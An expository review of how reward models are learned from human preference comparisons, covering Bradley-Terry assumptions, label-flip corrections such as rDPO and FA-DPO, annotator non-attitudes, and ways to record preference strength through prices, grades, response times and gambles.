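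They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated choice per person. The simulated choices had no noise, so the theory's guarantees did not apply. The distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning's single policy for everyone did worse than random on that measure. These figures suggest that, at least for coffee, losses in practice may be far smaller than the worst case.

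### Whether people's utilities share a unit

Average utility makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same thing for different people. We can't establish this from choices, because they depend only on the size of each person's preference relative to that person's noise. Suppose the 40% who favour poem B prefer it by only 2 units but choose more consistently, with a noise scale of 0.4. Their choices don't change, because 2 / 0.4 is 5, and annotators still choose A 53% of the time. But A's average utility is now higher than B's by 0.4. Whether the reward model ranked the poems correctly depends on whether these people care more about the difference or choose more consistently, and we can't determine which from any number of choices between the poems.

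Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same noise scale. They also need a common zero, because distortion is a ratio. If we added 10 to everyone's utility for both poems, the average utilities would be 11.2 and 12, and choosing A would lose about 7% of the available utility instead of 40%, even though everyone's preferences stayed the same. Brodkey and colleagues get their units from the coffee ratings, so they assume that one person's 4 means the same as another's. Response times or payments might show how strongly each person feels, but someone would still have to decide how much a second or a pound is worth to different people.

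One could therefore reject average utility as a goal. Majority voting treats everyone equally regardless of how much they care, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a reward model trained on pooled choices still weighs one person's preferences against another's. The weights depend on how consistently each person chooses and which answers the dataset happens to compare, and neither is a good reason to give someone's preferences more weight.

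## Wrong labels and answers with no preference behind them

An annotator can prefer poem A and still record a choice of poem B, perhaps by pressing the wrong button or losing track of which poem was which. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, treat this as a separate step after the annotator has made up their mind. If annotators would choose A with probability p, and random slips reverse a fraction ε of all labels, the recorded rate is

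(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

Suppose slips reverse 10% of labels. If labelers would choose A over B with probability p without slips, the recorded rate for A is 0.1 + 0.8p. With a true reward gap of 1, p is 73.1% and the recorded rate is 68.5%, which has log-odds of 0.78. With a true gap of 3, p is 95.3% and the recorded rate is 86.2%, which has log-odds of 1.83. The recorded rate can't exceed 90%, which has log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2, so no direct comparison can show a larger gap, however much better A is.

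Flips therefore shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. A larger noise scale would shrink all gaps by the same factor, so the gap of 3 would still come out three times as large as the gap of 1, but with flips it comes out only 2.4 times as large. A weaker KL penalty could make up for uniform shrinkage, but no value of β can correct this uneven distortion. Three gaps of 1 now add up to 2.3, which is more than any single gap can reach. If direct comparisons set the rewards, a policy would earn more total reward by giving an extremely dangerous medical answer if doing so made its poems slightly better on three other prompts.

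Flips also stop the gaps from adding up. If A is 3 better than B and B is 3 better than C, the inferred gaps of 1.83 add up to 3.67, but comparing A with C directly gives 2.18. The Bradley-Terry model is then misspecified, even if it perfectly describes annotators' preferences. The answers stay in the right order as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

### How often annotators agree

Agreement between annotators gives some idea of how many labels could be wrong, but the figures are easy to misread. Bansal and colleagues reported 62.7% agreement in 2023. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long AI-written reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Their agreement was 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts, on a scale where 0 is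 chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs.

The 2026 study's practical upper limit of 71.4% for any model trained on its labels is too low. If each expert picks the more popular report about 83% of the time, two experts will agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular report will match a single expert about 83% of the time and the majority of three experts about 92% of the time.

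Agreement also depends on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), annotators compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time and opposite verdicts 10.0% of the time. In the other 46%, one called a tie and the other didn't. If they had to guess instead of calling ties, they would have agreed at most about 67% of the time. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the 44.0% figure was 30% to 58%.

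We can also check whether people agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

If someone picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, they will give the same answer twice 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. We can't tell from self-agreement on a single pair whether this person has a firm preference but presses the wrong button 20% of the time, or never slips but has a weak preference, with a reward gap of 1.39.

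Comparing how often people agree with themselves and with each other can help distinguish error from differences in preference. Suppose 70% of choices favour poem A. If 70% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, two people will agree 58% of the time, but each person will always agree with themselves. If instead each person chooses A 70% of the time, people will agree with themselves only 58% of the time, the same rate at which they agree with each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) includes many people's judgments of the same answers to open-ended questions, which show how much people disagree. To find out how much of that disagreement is error, researchers would also need the same people to judge the same pairs again.

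### What a flagged label means

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, instead ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding mislabelled data, on five public datasets. Cleanlab flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one. It flagged 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600) and 48% of those in SHP, another dataset of human comparisons. In the other three datasets it flagged between 1.4% and 6.1%.

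The 39% is probably a share of single answers, two from each comparison, because the reward models in this study are trained on one answer at a time. That makes the figure hard to interpret, since the label "chosen" means that an answer was better than the other answer in its pair, not that it was good. Suppose the two answers in each pair vary independently in quality and annotators never make a mistake. In a quarter of pairs, both answers are below the median, but annotators still choose one. In another quarter, both are above the median, but annotators still reject one. A classifier that perfectly identified the answers above the median would then disagree with a quarter of all the labels. If answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, the share would be higher.

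This may explain why the two datasets of comparisons have so many flags. The three datasets with few flags, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, have scores for individual answers, so a low label there does mean a bad answer.

Reversing a comparison mislabels both answers. If all the flags in HH-RLHF were random errors, annotators would have reversed 39% of comparisons. No reward model could then predict more than 61% of the recorded choices, and no inferred reward gap could exceed 0.45. If a model predicts more than 61% of new choices, the flags cannot all be random errors.

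Even a flag on a whole comparison could reflect a fair disagreement. In HH-RLHF, a classifier that has mostly learned what is helpful may contradict an annotator who carefully chose the more harmless answer. The 39% therefore measures how often a model disagrees with the labels, and we don't know how many of the disputed labels are wrong.

### Errors on close pairs and on difficult ones

Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across pairs. Suppose half of all pairs have a true gap of 1 and the other half a true gap of 3. In every row of this table except the first, slips reverse 10% of labels overall, but which pairs they affect differs from row to row.

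| Where the flips occur | Inferred gap when the true gap is 1 | Inferred gap when the true gap is 3 | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| 10% of all pairs | 0.78 | 1.83 | 2.4 |
| 20% of pairs with a gap of 1 | 0.57 | 3.00 | 5.3 |
| 20% of pairs with a gap of 3 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.2 |

Extra labeling errors on close pairs exaggerate the difference between small and large gaps, while extra errors on pairs that are far apart nearly erase it. A developer who knew only that 10% of labels were wrong couldn't tell which of these distortions had occurred.

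The case in the last row can occur because two answers can be far apart in value and still be hard to judge, as when a layperson misses a dangerous dose in a medical answer. Such errors distort the scale most because they hide the most important differences in value.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the worse answer more often when the gap between the answers is small, so low agreement on slight preferences does not by itself show that people are also making slips. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* responded to the low self-agreement by testing its reward model only on the 291 pairs labeled "much better". This probably removed many unreliable labels, but the reward model's 72.8% accuracy therefore applies only to pairs on which people had strong opinions.

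### Correcting the loss for flips

If developers know the flip rate, they can correct for it during training. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, does this by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Let L₁ be DPO's ordinary loss for the recorded choice and L₂ its loss for the opposite choice. The corrected loss is

( (1 − ε) × L₁ − ε × L₂ ) / (1 − 2ε)

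For example, suppose 10% of labels are reversed (ε = 0.1) and the policy currently gives the annotator's true choice a probability of 73%. DPO's loss is 0.31 if the label is right and 1.31 if it is reversed, while the corrected loss is 0.19 and 1.44. Over nine right labels and one reversed label, the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as DPO's loss when every label is right.

The correction depends on ε, the share of labels flipped by mistake, which developers can't estimate from the choices alone. A recorded preference rate of 73% implies a reward gap of 1 if no labels are flipped, 1.3 if 10% are, and 2.0 if 20% are. Developers could estimate ε by giving annotators test pairs with known answers, but such pairs are usually easy, so the estimate would probably be too low for difficult pairs.

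Setting ε too high can also make the reward gap grow without limit. If annotators choose A 95% of the time and the developer assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, the true rate would have to be 106%. No gap can produce that rate, so training keeps widening it. With only one label per pair, every recorded rate is 100%, and the gaps are limited only because the model has to treat similar pairs alike.

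Conservative DPO (cDPO) adds the loss for the recorded label and the loss for the reversed label, weighted by 1 − ε and ε, instead of subtracting one from the other. With ε at 0.1, a single label can't push the gap above 2.2. But cDPO doesn't undo the effect of flipped labels. It adds more uncertainty to the recorded labels, so a true gap of 1, which flips have already reduced to 0.78, falls to 0.61.

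Both methods use the same ε for every pair. Xu and colleagues' FA-DPO estimates a separate ε for each pair from the length of the answers, how well the language model predicts their text, and the size of the reward gap the current policy implies. Training alternates between improving this estimate and improving the policy. FA-DPO puts ε into the predicted choice rate, using the formula at the start of this section, rather than correcting the loss afterwards.

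The next table shows how strongly one label pushes the reward gap towards the recorded choice when ε is 0.1. I calculated the values from Xu and colleagues' formulas for each method.

| Probability the policy gives the recorded choice | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

When a label strongly contradicts the policy, rDPO pushes harder than DPO, while FA-DPO nearly ignores the label. Ignoring such labels protects the policy from slips, but it also makes it harder for a correct label to change a mistaken policy and gives less weight to annotators with unusual tastes. If the estimated ε rises above 0.5, FA-DPO trains the policy towards the opposite of what the annotator recorded. The estimate could easily be wrong, since long answers might make people's choices noisier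 without causing any slips.

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the scores the reward model gives to similar answers, then drops the labels that fit worst. They set the share to drop equal to the estimated error rate, so this method also needs an estimate of that rate. After they reversed 20% of the labels in HelpSteer, SelectiveRM had an average squared error of 0.063 on clean test labels, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training and 0.066 for the best competing methods.

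The SelectiveRM paper gives only the overall rates at which labels were artificially flipped, so the results don't show how well the method handles errors concentrated on difficult items. The method also assumes that similar texts should have similar labels. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose look almost identical, so SelectiveRM might drop the label that identifies the dangerous one.

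### When there may be no preference to record

All these corrections assume that the annotator had a preference and that something went wrong in recording it. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. He attributed this to people answering questions on which they had no opinion.

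Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types:

- **Non-attitude:** The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.
- **Constructed preference:** The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
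- **Measurement artifact:** The task fails to capture what the annotator thinks. A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 from the same person, who probably hadn't read it properly on one of the two occasions.
- **Genuine preference:** The annotator has a real view, though it may not be fully settled.

They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that lead to constructed preferences, and fix the tasks that cause artifacts. They suggest telling the types apart by asking the same question again later, rewording it, swapping the order of the answers, and asking other questions about the same value. These checks can't detect people who understand the question differently, because someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean comforting may both answer consistently.

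In pairwise data, guesses have the same effect as flipped labels. If 20% of the answers are coin tosses and the rest favor a response at rate p, the recorded rate is 0.8p + 0.1, the same as if slips had reversed 10% of labels. Guesses therefore distort the reward scale nonlinearly even if annotators never press the wrong button.

### What the two datasets show

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their ideas on PRISM and on PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated responses to two very similar prompts. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases (20%). But the prompts and responses were both identical in only 65 of the 136, so in the others the person may have thought one response was better.

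They then examined 44 cases with the same prompt, response and model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for their large differences, the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so all 18 cases of small talk were almost certain to count as non-attitudes. The polite reply to "Hello" might have scored 100 because it appeared next to a rude reply and 10 because it appeared next to a livelier one.

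PluriHarms compared people's scores on three pairs of prompts that it treated as equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Annotators scored the first wording 14.9 points higher on average. If they had answered randomly, the differences would mostly have cancelled out, so many annotators were probably responding to something in the wording.

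The paper's two main figures also come from PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and the more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, but in the abstract they describe the full 13.2 points as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent annotators.

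Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To simulate a small annotation project, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts.

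A more serious problem is how they measured consistency. They took the variance of a person's scores for different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, and divided it by the variance they would expect from grouping that person's scores at random. This doesn't test whether people give the same answer when they see a prompt again. Suppose five prompts on one theme range from mild to severe. Someone who scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 will look inconsistent, and someone who gives all five a 95 will look perfectly consistent, though the first may well have the clearer view of harm.

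This could also explain why the less consistent annotators gave lower scores. People who save high scores for the most severe prompts will score lower on average and vary more within each theme. Removing them would make the data stricter by excluding a reasonable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

### Whether inconsistency means there is no preference

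Even a proper test of repeated answers can't establish that someone has no preference. A person who chooses poem A over poem B 60% of the time has a weak preference for it, but will give the same answer twice only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Consistent answers don't prove a preference either, since people may remember their earlier answer or follow a simple rule.

Random-utility models, such as Thurstone and Bradley-Terry, treat inconsistent choices as information about the strength of a preference. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, this counts as a weak preference for A, with a utility gap of 1.10 under Bradley-Terry. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often right for constructed preferences, but they object that these models don't distinguish a constructed preference from a non-attitude, or from choices that depend on things a reward model shouldn't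 learn, such as wording or the order of the answers.

Non-attitudes aren't much of a problem when a model learns from one person's choices between two answers. Someone who guesses will choose each answer about half the time, so the model will infer a reward gap of about zero, which is sensible for someone with no preference. Non-attitudes matter more when developers pool many people's choices. If people choose A 75% of the time overall, each person might choose it three times out of four, or half might always choose it while the other half guess. The model infers a gap of 1.10 in both cases, even though everyone with a preference in the second case always chooses A.

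Developers can deal with some unwanted influences by randomising them. If the order of the answers is random, a person who always picks the first one is in effect guessing, which distorts the reward scale but doesn't favour either answer. Randomising the order can't remove the influence of an answer's own features, such as its length or confident tone.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to estimate one person's consistency reliably, but this seems optimistic. With 20 repeats, someone whose true self-agreement rate is 68% could easily score anywhere from 48% to 88%. That range is too wide for deciding whether to exclude an individual, but developers could combine the repeats from many annotators to find which kinds of questions produce the least stable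 answers.

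## Feedback that records the strength of a preference

Even if annotators always picked the answer they thought better, their choices wouldn't show how much each improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum prove that any training method that uses only such choices will sometimes select a model that the developer likes less than another available one.

### Two developers with the same data

The proof needs only two prompts, a medical question and a request for a goldfish poem. Suppose two models differ only on these prompts, with Model 1 giving the better medical answer and Model 2 writing the better poem. A hospital values the better medical answer at 3 and the better poem at 1, while a children's publisher values them at 1 and 3. If the two prompts are equally common, the hospital prefers Model 1 and the publisher prefers Model 2.

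But the hospital and the publisher agree on which of any two answers to the same prompt is better, so error-free annotators would record the same choices for both, however many comparisons they made. A training method that receives identical data returns the same model, which is wrong for at least one of the two developers.

The theorem concerns the preferences of a single developer, so this problem doesn't come from disagreement among annotators. Such trade-offs also occur in training in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss.

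Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a language model that has already learned m ways of answering but can't always tell which one suits a question. For any training method, they construct a goal for which the trained model achieves only 1/√m of the available utility, up to a constant factor, even with unlimited error-free comparisons.

They think the problem is worst for reasoning. Going back to check a step makes most answers slightly worse to read, but it corrects a few that would otherwise be wrong. For each of 50 questions, they took two correct answers, one that backtracked and one that didn't, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them in place of an annotator. It chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Because both answers were always correct, the experiment doesn't measure how much backtracking helps.

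### How errors could reveal strength

The proof works because the labels record only the order of the answers. If annotators make more errors when two answers are close, the hospital and the publisher get different data. Under the Bradley-Terry model with s set to 1, the hospital's annotators would choose the better medical answer 95% of the time and the better poem 73% of the time. For the publisher's annotators, these percentages would be swapped. With enough repeated choices, both developers could recover the gaps between answers and select the right model.

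This escape needs a known link function and equal noise on both prompts. Zhao and colleagues give a case in which it fails even though choices follow a form of the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose annotators choose A over B with probability

u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

The fitted rewards are then the logarithms of the utilities. Multiplying both utilities for the medical question by 10 changes how much the question matters but leaves every choice rate the same. In this case, the guaranteed share of the available utility can fall to about 1/m.

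A little direct information about the strength of preferences can help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that the loss stays within a constant factor if the number of questions about utility is proportional to (log m)². Annotators might, for example, give this kind of information by flagging especially bad answers.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum had five people price more than 25,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH data. For each pair, the annotators picked the better answer and stated the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the other. They reported that adding a price took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. One annotator would pay 6.34 to get a full answer to a question about data structures instead of a reply that contained only a spreadsheet error. The price for a somewhat more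 informative explanation of the nuclear family was 0.13.

To train on these prices, Whitfill and Slocum changed DPO so that it fits the reward gap directly to the stated amount w. As before, t is how much further the policy has shifted towards the better answer than towards the worse one, so the training minimises

(β × t − w)²

No link function appears in this formula. The table compares the resulting policies with ordinary DPO.

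| | DPO | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the model the annotator preferred (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Same, where the two methods disagreed (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Ranked held-out pairs correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows come from a direct test of the theorem. Annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts, judging each prompt separately and then the models as a whole. The percentages in the second row add up to more than 100 because a method also counted as correct if the annotator had no preference between the models. Without those ties, prices led to the preferred model in 32 cases and DPO in 4.

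That is a clear difference, but the people who set the prices also chose between the models. Someone who has just written prices of 10, 1 and 1 may choose a model by adding them up. The test therefore shows that people's prices agree with their overall judgments, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the prices are right. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the 7-point advantage may be somewhat too high.

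The results from ordinary training are weaker. Both Arena-Hard scores are low and have no error bars. The size of the advantage also depends on the KL penalty, β. With β at 0.01, the policy trained on prices ranked 65% of held-out pairs correctly and DPO ranked 50% correctly, but with β at 0.25 both ranked only 34% correctly, which is worse than guessing. In a simulation that used exact reward gaps in place of prices, the method's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's. This shows how valuable perfect strength labels would be, but labels from people contain errors.

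### Two arguments against Bradley-Terry

Whitfill and Slocum also use the prices to argue that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Their first argument, mentioned earlier, is that the amounts don't follow a logistic curve.

The model adds noise to a fixed gap for each pair, as in Kallus's account of choice, and the logistic assumption doesn't restrict how the gaps vary across pairs. A researcher who collected only pairs of nearly equal answers would see a narrow distribution of prices, and one who mixed good answers with ones containing spreadsheet errors would see a wide one, even if the same logistic noise affected every judgment. Testing the logistic assumption would require many prices for the same pair, but each pair in the training data has a price from only one annotator.

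Whitfill and Slocum's other argument compares errors on held-out pairs. The squared difference between the learned reward gap and the stated price was 56% smaller for the policy trained on prices than for DPO, and they conclude that the prices contain information about preference strength that DPO misses. This may be true, but the comparison favours the policy trained on prices, because it was trained to minimise this same error. DPO learns gaps in units of noise, so it could get every relative size right and still show a large error, for example by learning gaps of 2, 4 and 6 when the true prices were 1, 2 and 3.

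Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the prices to have the same spread as Bradley-Terry rewards, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose DPO's gaps and the prices both average zero, have the same spread, and have a correlation of 0.3. Multiplying every gap by 0.3 would reduce the squared error by 35% without changing the gaps' relative sizes. Fitting to prices produces this kind of shrinkage automatically, but nothing in DPO does. Comparing how well each method's gaps correlate with the prices would have been a fairer test.

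### Imaginary money and unequal wealth

The annotators never paid the prices they named. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing a 2005 meta-analysis, which they read as showing that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly. If people double every price because the money is imaginary, the results don't suffer, since the unit is arbitrary. It is more serious if they exaggerate some prices more than others. An annotator might name a high price for correcting a dangerous medical answer because that seems responsible, yet report honestly on poems. The prompts also came from other people, so a price may reflect how much annotators think someone else should care.

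As an alternative to prices in money, Whitfill and Slocum set the value of a reference improvement to 1 and asked annotators to value other improvements relative to it. This avoids the imaginary payment but relies on magnitude estimation, which again raises doubts about whether people can report ratios. In a small test, agreement between annotators was about 67%, so asking for prices doesn't remove ordinary disagreement either.

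Treating money as a scale of utility also assumes that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1 to the person paying. This is plausible for small sums but less so for an improvement that could prevent a serious injury, because someone with $100 can't offer $1,000 however much they care.

Richer annotators may also offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's offers by the standard deviation of those offers, so a person who offers $10 and $20 counts the same as one who offers $1 and $2. This removes the effect of wealth if wealth multiplies all of a person's offers by the same factor. But it would also remove a real difference in how much the two people care about good answers.

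### Grades and ties

Graded choices already contain some information about strength. Developers who use the grades have mostly assigned numbers to them, deciding for themselves how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better". The Llama 2 team tried requiring the reward gap to exceed a margin of 3, 2, 1 or 0, depending on the grade. NVIDIA instead multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. Others have turned the grades into choice rates such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, which correspond to reward gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6 under the logistic link.

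Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate the boundaries between grades from the data. They order the grades from "B much better" to "A much better" and assume that

P(grade k or lower) = F( τₖ − (r(A) − r(B)) )

where F is logistic and τₖ is the boundary above grade k. Suppose there are four grades with boundaries at −2, 0 and 2. If A is 3 better than B, annotators choose A 95% of the time and call it "much better" 73% of the time. If A is 5 better, they choose it 99% of the time and call it "much better" 95% of the time. The second kind of rate changes much more between these two gaps, so grades can help to measure differences that are too large for choices alone.

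The approach still assumes that the noise is logistic and that everyone means the same thing by "much better". The second assumption may not have held in HelpSteer3, where the vendors' annotators tended to use different grades.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested each on two benchmarks. Their best version, in which the boundaries are symmetric around zero, beat all three older approaches in 7 of the 12 comparisons. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. When they trained models by the older approaches and added boundaries afterwards, the best figures were 16.1% and 48.7%. So fitting the boundaries during training helps to predict grades, but doesn't consistently improve how well the models rank answers.

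Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response higher by an average of 0.50, compared with 3.83 for a standard Bradley-Terry model. These gaps depend on each model's unit of reward, which was also the problem with the comparison of prices. When a model fits every grade, doubling its rewards and boundaries together lowers the loss further, so they add a penalty on large boundaries. The penalty also shrinks the reward gaps, which makes mistakes look smaller. Their model did make fewer mistakes, 282 against 433, and that count doesn't depend on the unit.

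*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling annotators what each grade means as a number. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population prefers the answer, and a tie would count as 50%. The key assumption is that annotators' labels, converted to these numbers, average out to the true share of people who prefer the answer. Under this assumption, graded labels have the same average as win-or-loss labels but less random variation.

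They tested this with labels simulated from a reward model. A small Llama model trained on wins and losses scored 76.7% on RewardBench. Allowing ties raised the score to 80.2%, and allowing five grades raised it to 81.0%. In another test, they kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share of ties. Shares up to 75% made little consistent difference. Training only on ties failed, because a model can fit them all by giving every answer the same reward.

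These simulated labels satisfied the assumption by construction. A real annotator would have to predict how the population would vote, and even a tiny improvement that everyone prefers would get a label of 100%.

### Comparing one improvement with another

Annotators could instead say which of two improvements is larger. The hospital's annotators would say the medical improvement is larger than the poem's, and the publisher's would say the opposite. One such judgment would distinguish the two datasets in the impossibility proof.

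More of these judgments can produce a scale. If the step from poem C to poem B is the same size as the step from B to A, then A is twice as far above C as B is. *ResponseRank* mentions a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, such judgments determine utilities except for the choice of zero and unit. But people must be able to compare differences consistently, and the experiments on loudness give some reason to doubt that they can.

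Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, train DPO with labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger. When a label marks the preference for A over B as stronger than the preference for C over D, they use the policy's current gap between C and D as a margin that the gap between A and B should exceed. They hold the gap between C and D fixed during each step, because otherwise the policy could reduce the loss by reversing the preference for C over D. The loss is still logistic, so the sizes of the learned gaps still depend partly on that formula.

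No people took part in the experiments. In the main one, AI scores for the answers determined which comparison in each pair had the larger lead. When comparisons were paired at random, the correlation between the policy's gaps and the differences in AI scores rose from 0.29 for DPO to 0.36, while accuracy on new pairs stayed at 71%. Another way of choosing the pairs, which gave weak and strong preferences equal emphasis, raised accuracy to 80% but lowered the correlation to 0.24.

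In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons. The policy's answers beat DPO's 62% of the time according to a separate reward model, compared with 57% for a policy that used the AI scores as margins. But the first policy's gaps correlated only slightly better with the scores than DPO's did (0.14 against 0.12), so a better scale may not explain the higher win rate.

### How long a choice takes

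People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so a clock might record strength at no extra cost. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, which describes a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. Evidence starts at 0 and drifts towards A at a rate equal to the reward gap. The annotator chooses A when the evidence reaches a and B when it reaches −a. Then

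P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × a × (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with s equal to 1/(2a). If we count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the model also implies that

(r(A) − r(B)) / a = average choice / average decision time

The table shows what happens when a is 1. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Reward gap | Better answer chosen | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
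| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

When the gap in reward between two options grows from 3 to 6, people's choices barely change, but their response time halves. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error in estimates made from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times avoids this. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same kind of model to study systems that adapt to new people from examples. It shows that such a system can't always recover people's rewards from choices alone, but can if it also has response times.

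The formula uses decision time, but measured response times also include reading time. Researchers often treat this extra time as constant for images, but a long medical answer takes longer to read than a poem. More cautious annotators also have a larger a, so they take longer over every choice. If the noise in the evidence, the drift and a are all twice as large for the medical question as for the poem, the choices and decision times are the same for both. Response times therefore can't show that one prompt matters more than another unless we assume that the noise is the same for both.

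ResponseRank makes the weaker assumption that an annotator's faster choices reflect stronger preferences. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones a larger reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Only the order within each list matters, so an annotator's being slow at everything has no effect. An extra item with a fixed gap of 0 goes at the bottom of every list to keep the other gaps positive. The probability that a comparison comes next in the list is e^gap divided by the sum of e^gap over all the items left. With only one comparison in the list, this gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

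On simulated data, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as a Bradley-Terry model to match it. It did poorly with real response times from MultiPref. MultiPref's annotators also had to grade their preferences, rate several qualities and give reasons, so the recorded times may be a poor measure of how hard the choice was.

The same dataset also recorded whether annotators called each preference clear or slight, and how many of the four annotators agreed. Ranking comparisons by stated strength improved the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Ranking them by agreement improved it by 3.0 points, and matched the standard model with about 30% fewer pairs. But each of those pairs needed four judgments, so this doesn't save annotators' time.

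### Choices between gambles

Economists have a classical way to measure differences in utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on a formal footing in the 1940s. Offer someone poem B for certain, or a gamble that gives the excellent poem A with probability p and the bad poem C otherwise. Then vary p until the person has no preference. At that point,

u(B) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(C)

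If u(C) is 1, u(B) is 2 and u(A) is 4, as with the cautious and bold styles, p is one third. Anyone who would accept the gamble at one third should also prefer the bold style, which succeeds half the time.

Gambles can also compare the strength of preferences across prompts. The hospital should be indifferent between a guaranteed improvement to the poem and a one-in-three chance of the medical improvement. The publisher would prefer the better poem even if the medical improvement were guaranteed.

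This method depends very little on the link function. If choices are noisy, people are indifferent when they choose each option half the time, and every symmetric link assigns a gap of zero to a 50% choice rate. The relative sizes of the gaps then follow from the known probability p. A trained policy is a gamble over answers, so choices involving gambles also matter for maximising average reward. Whitfill and Slocum make this connection in their proof and suggest gambles for future work.

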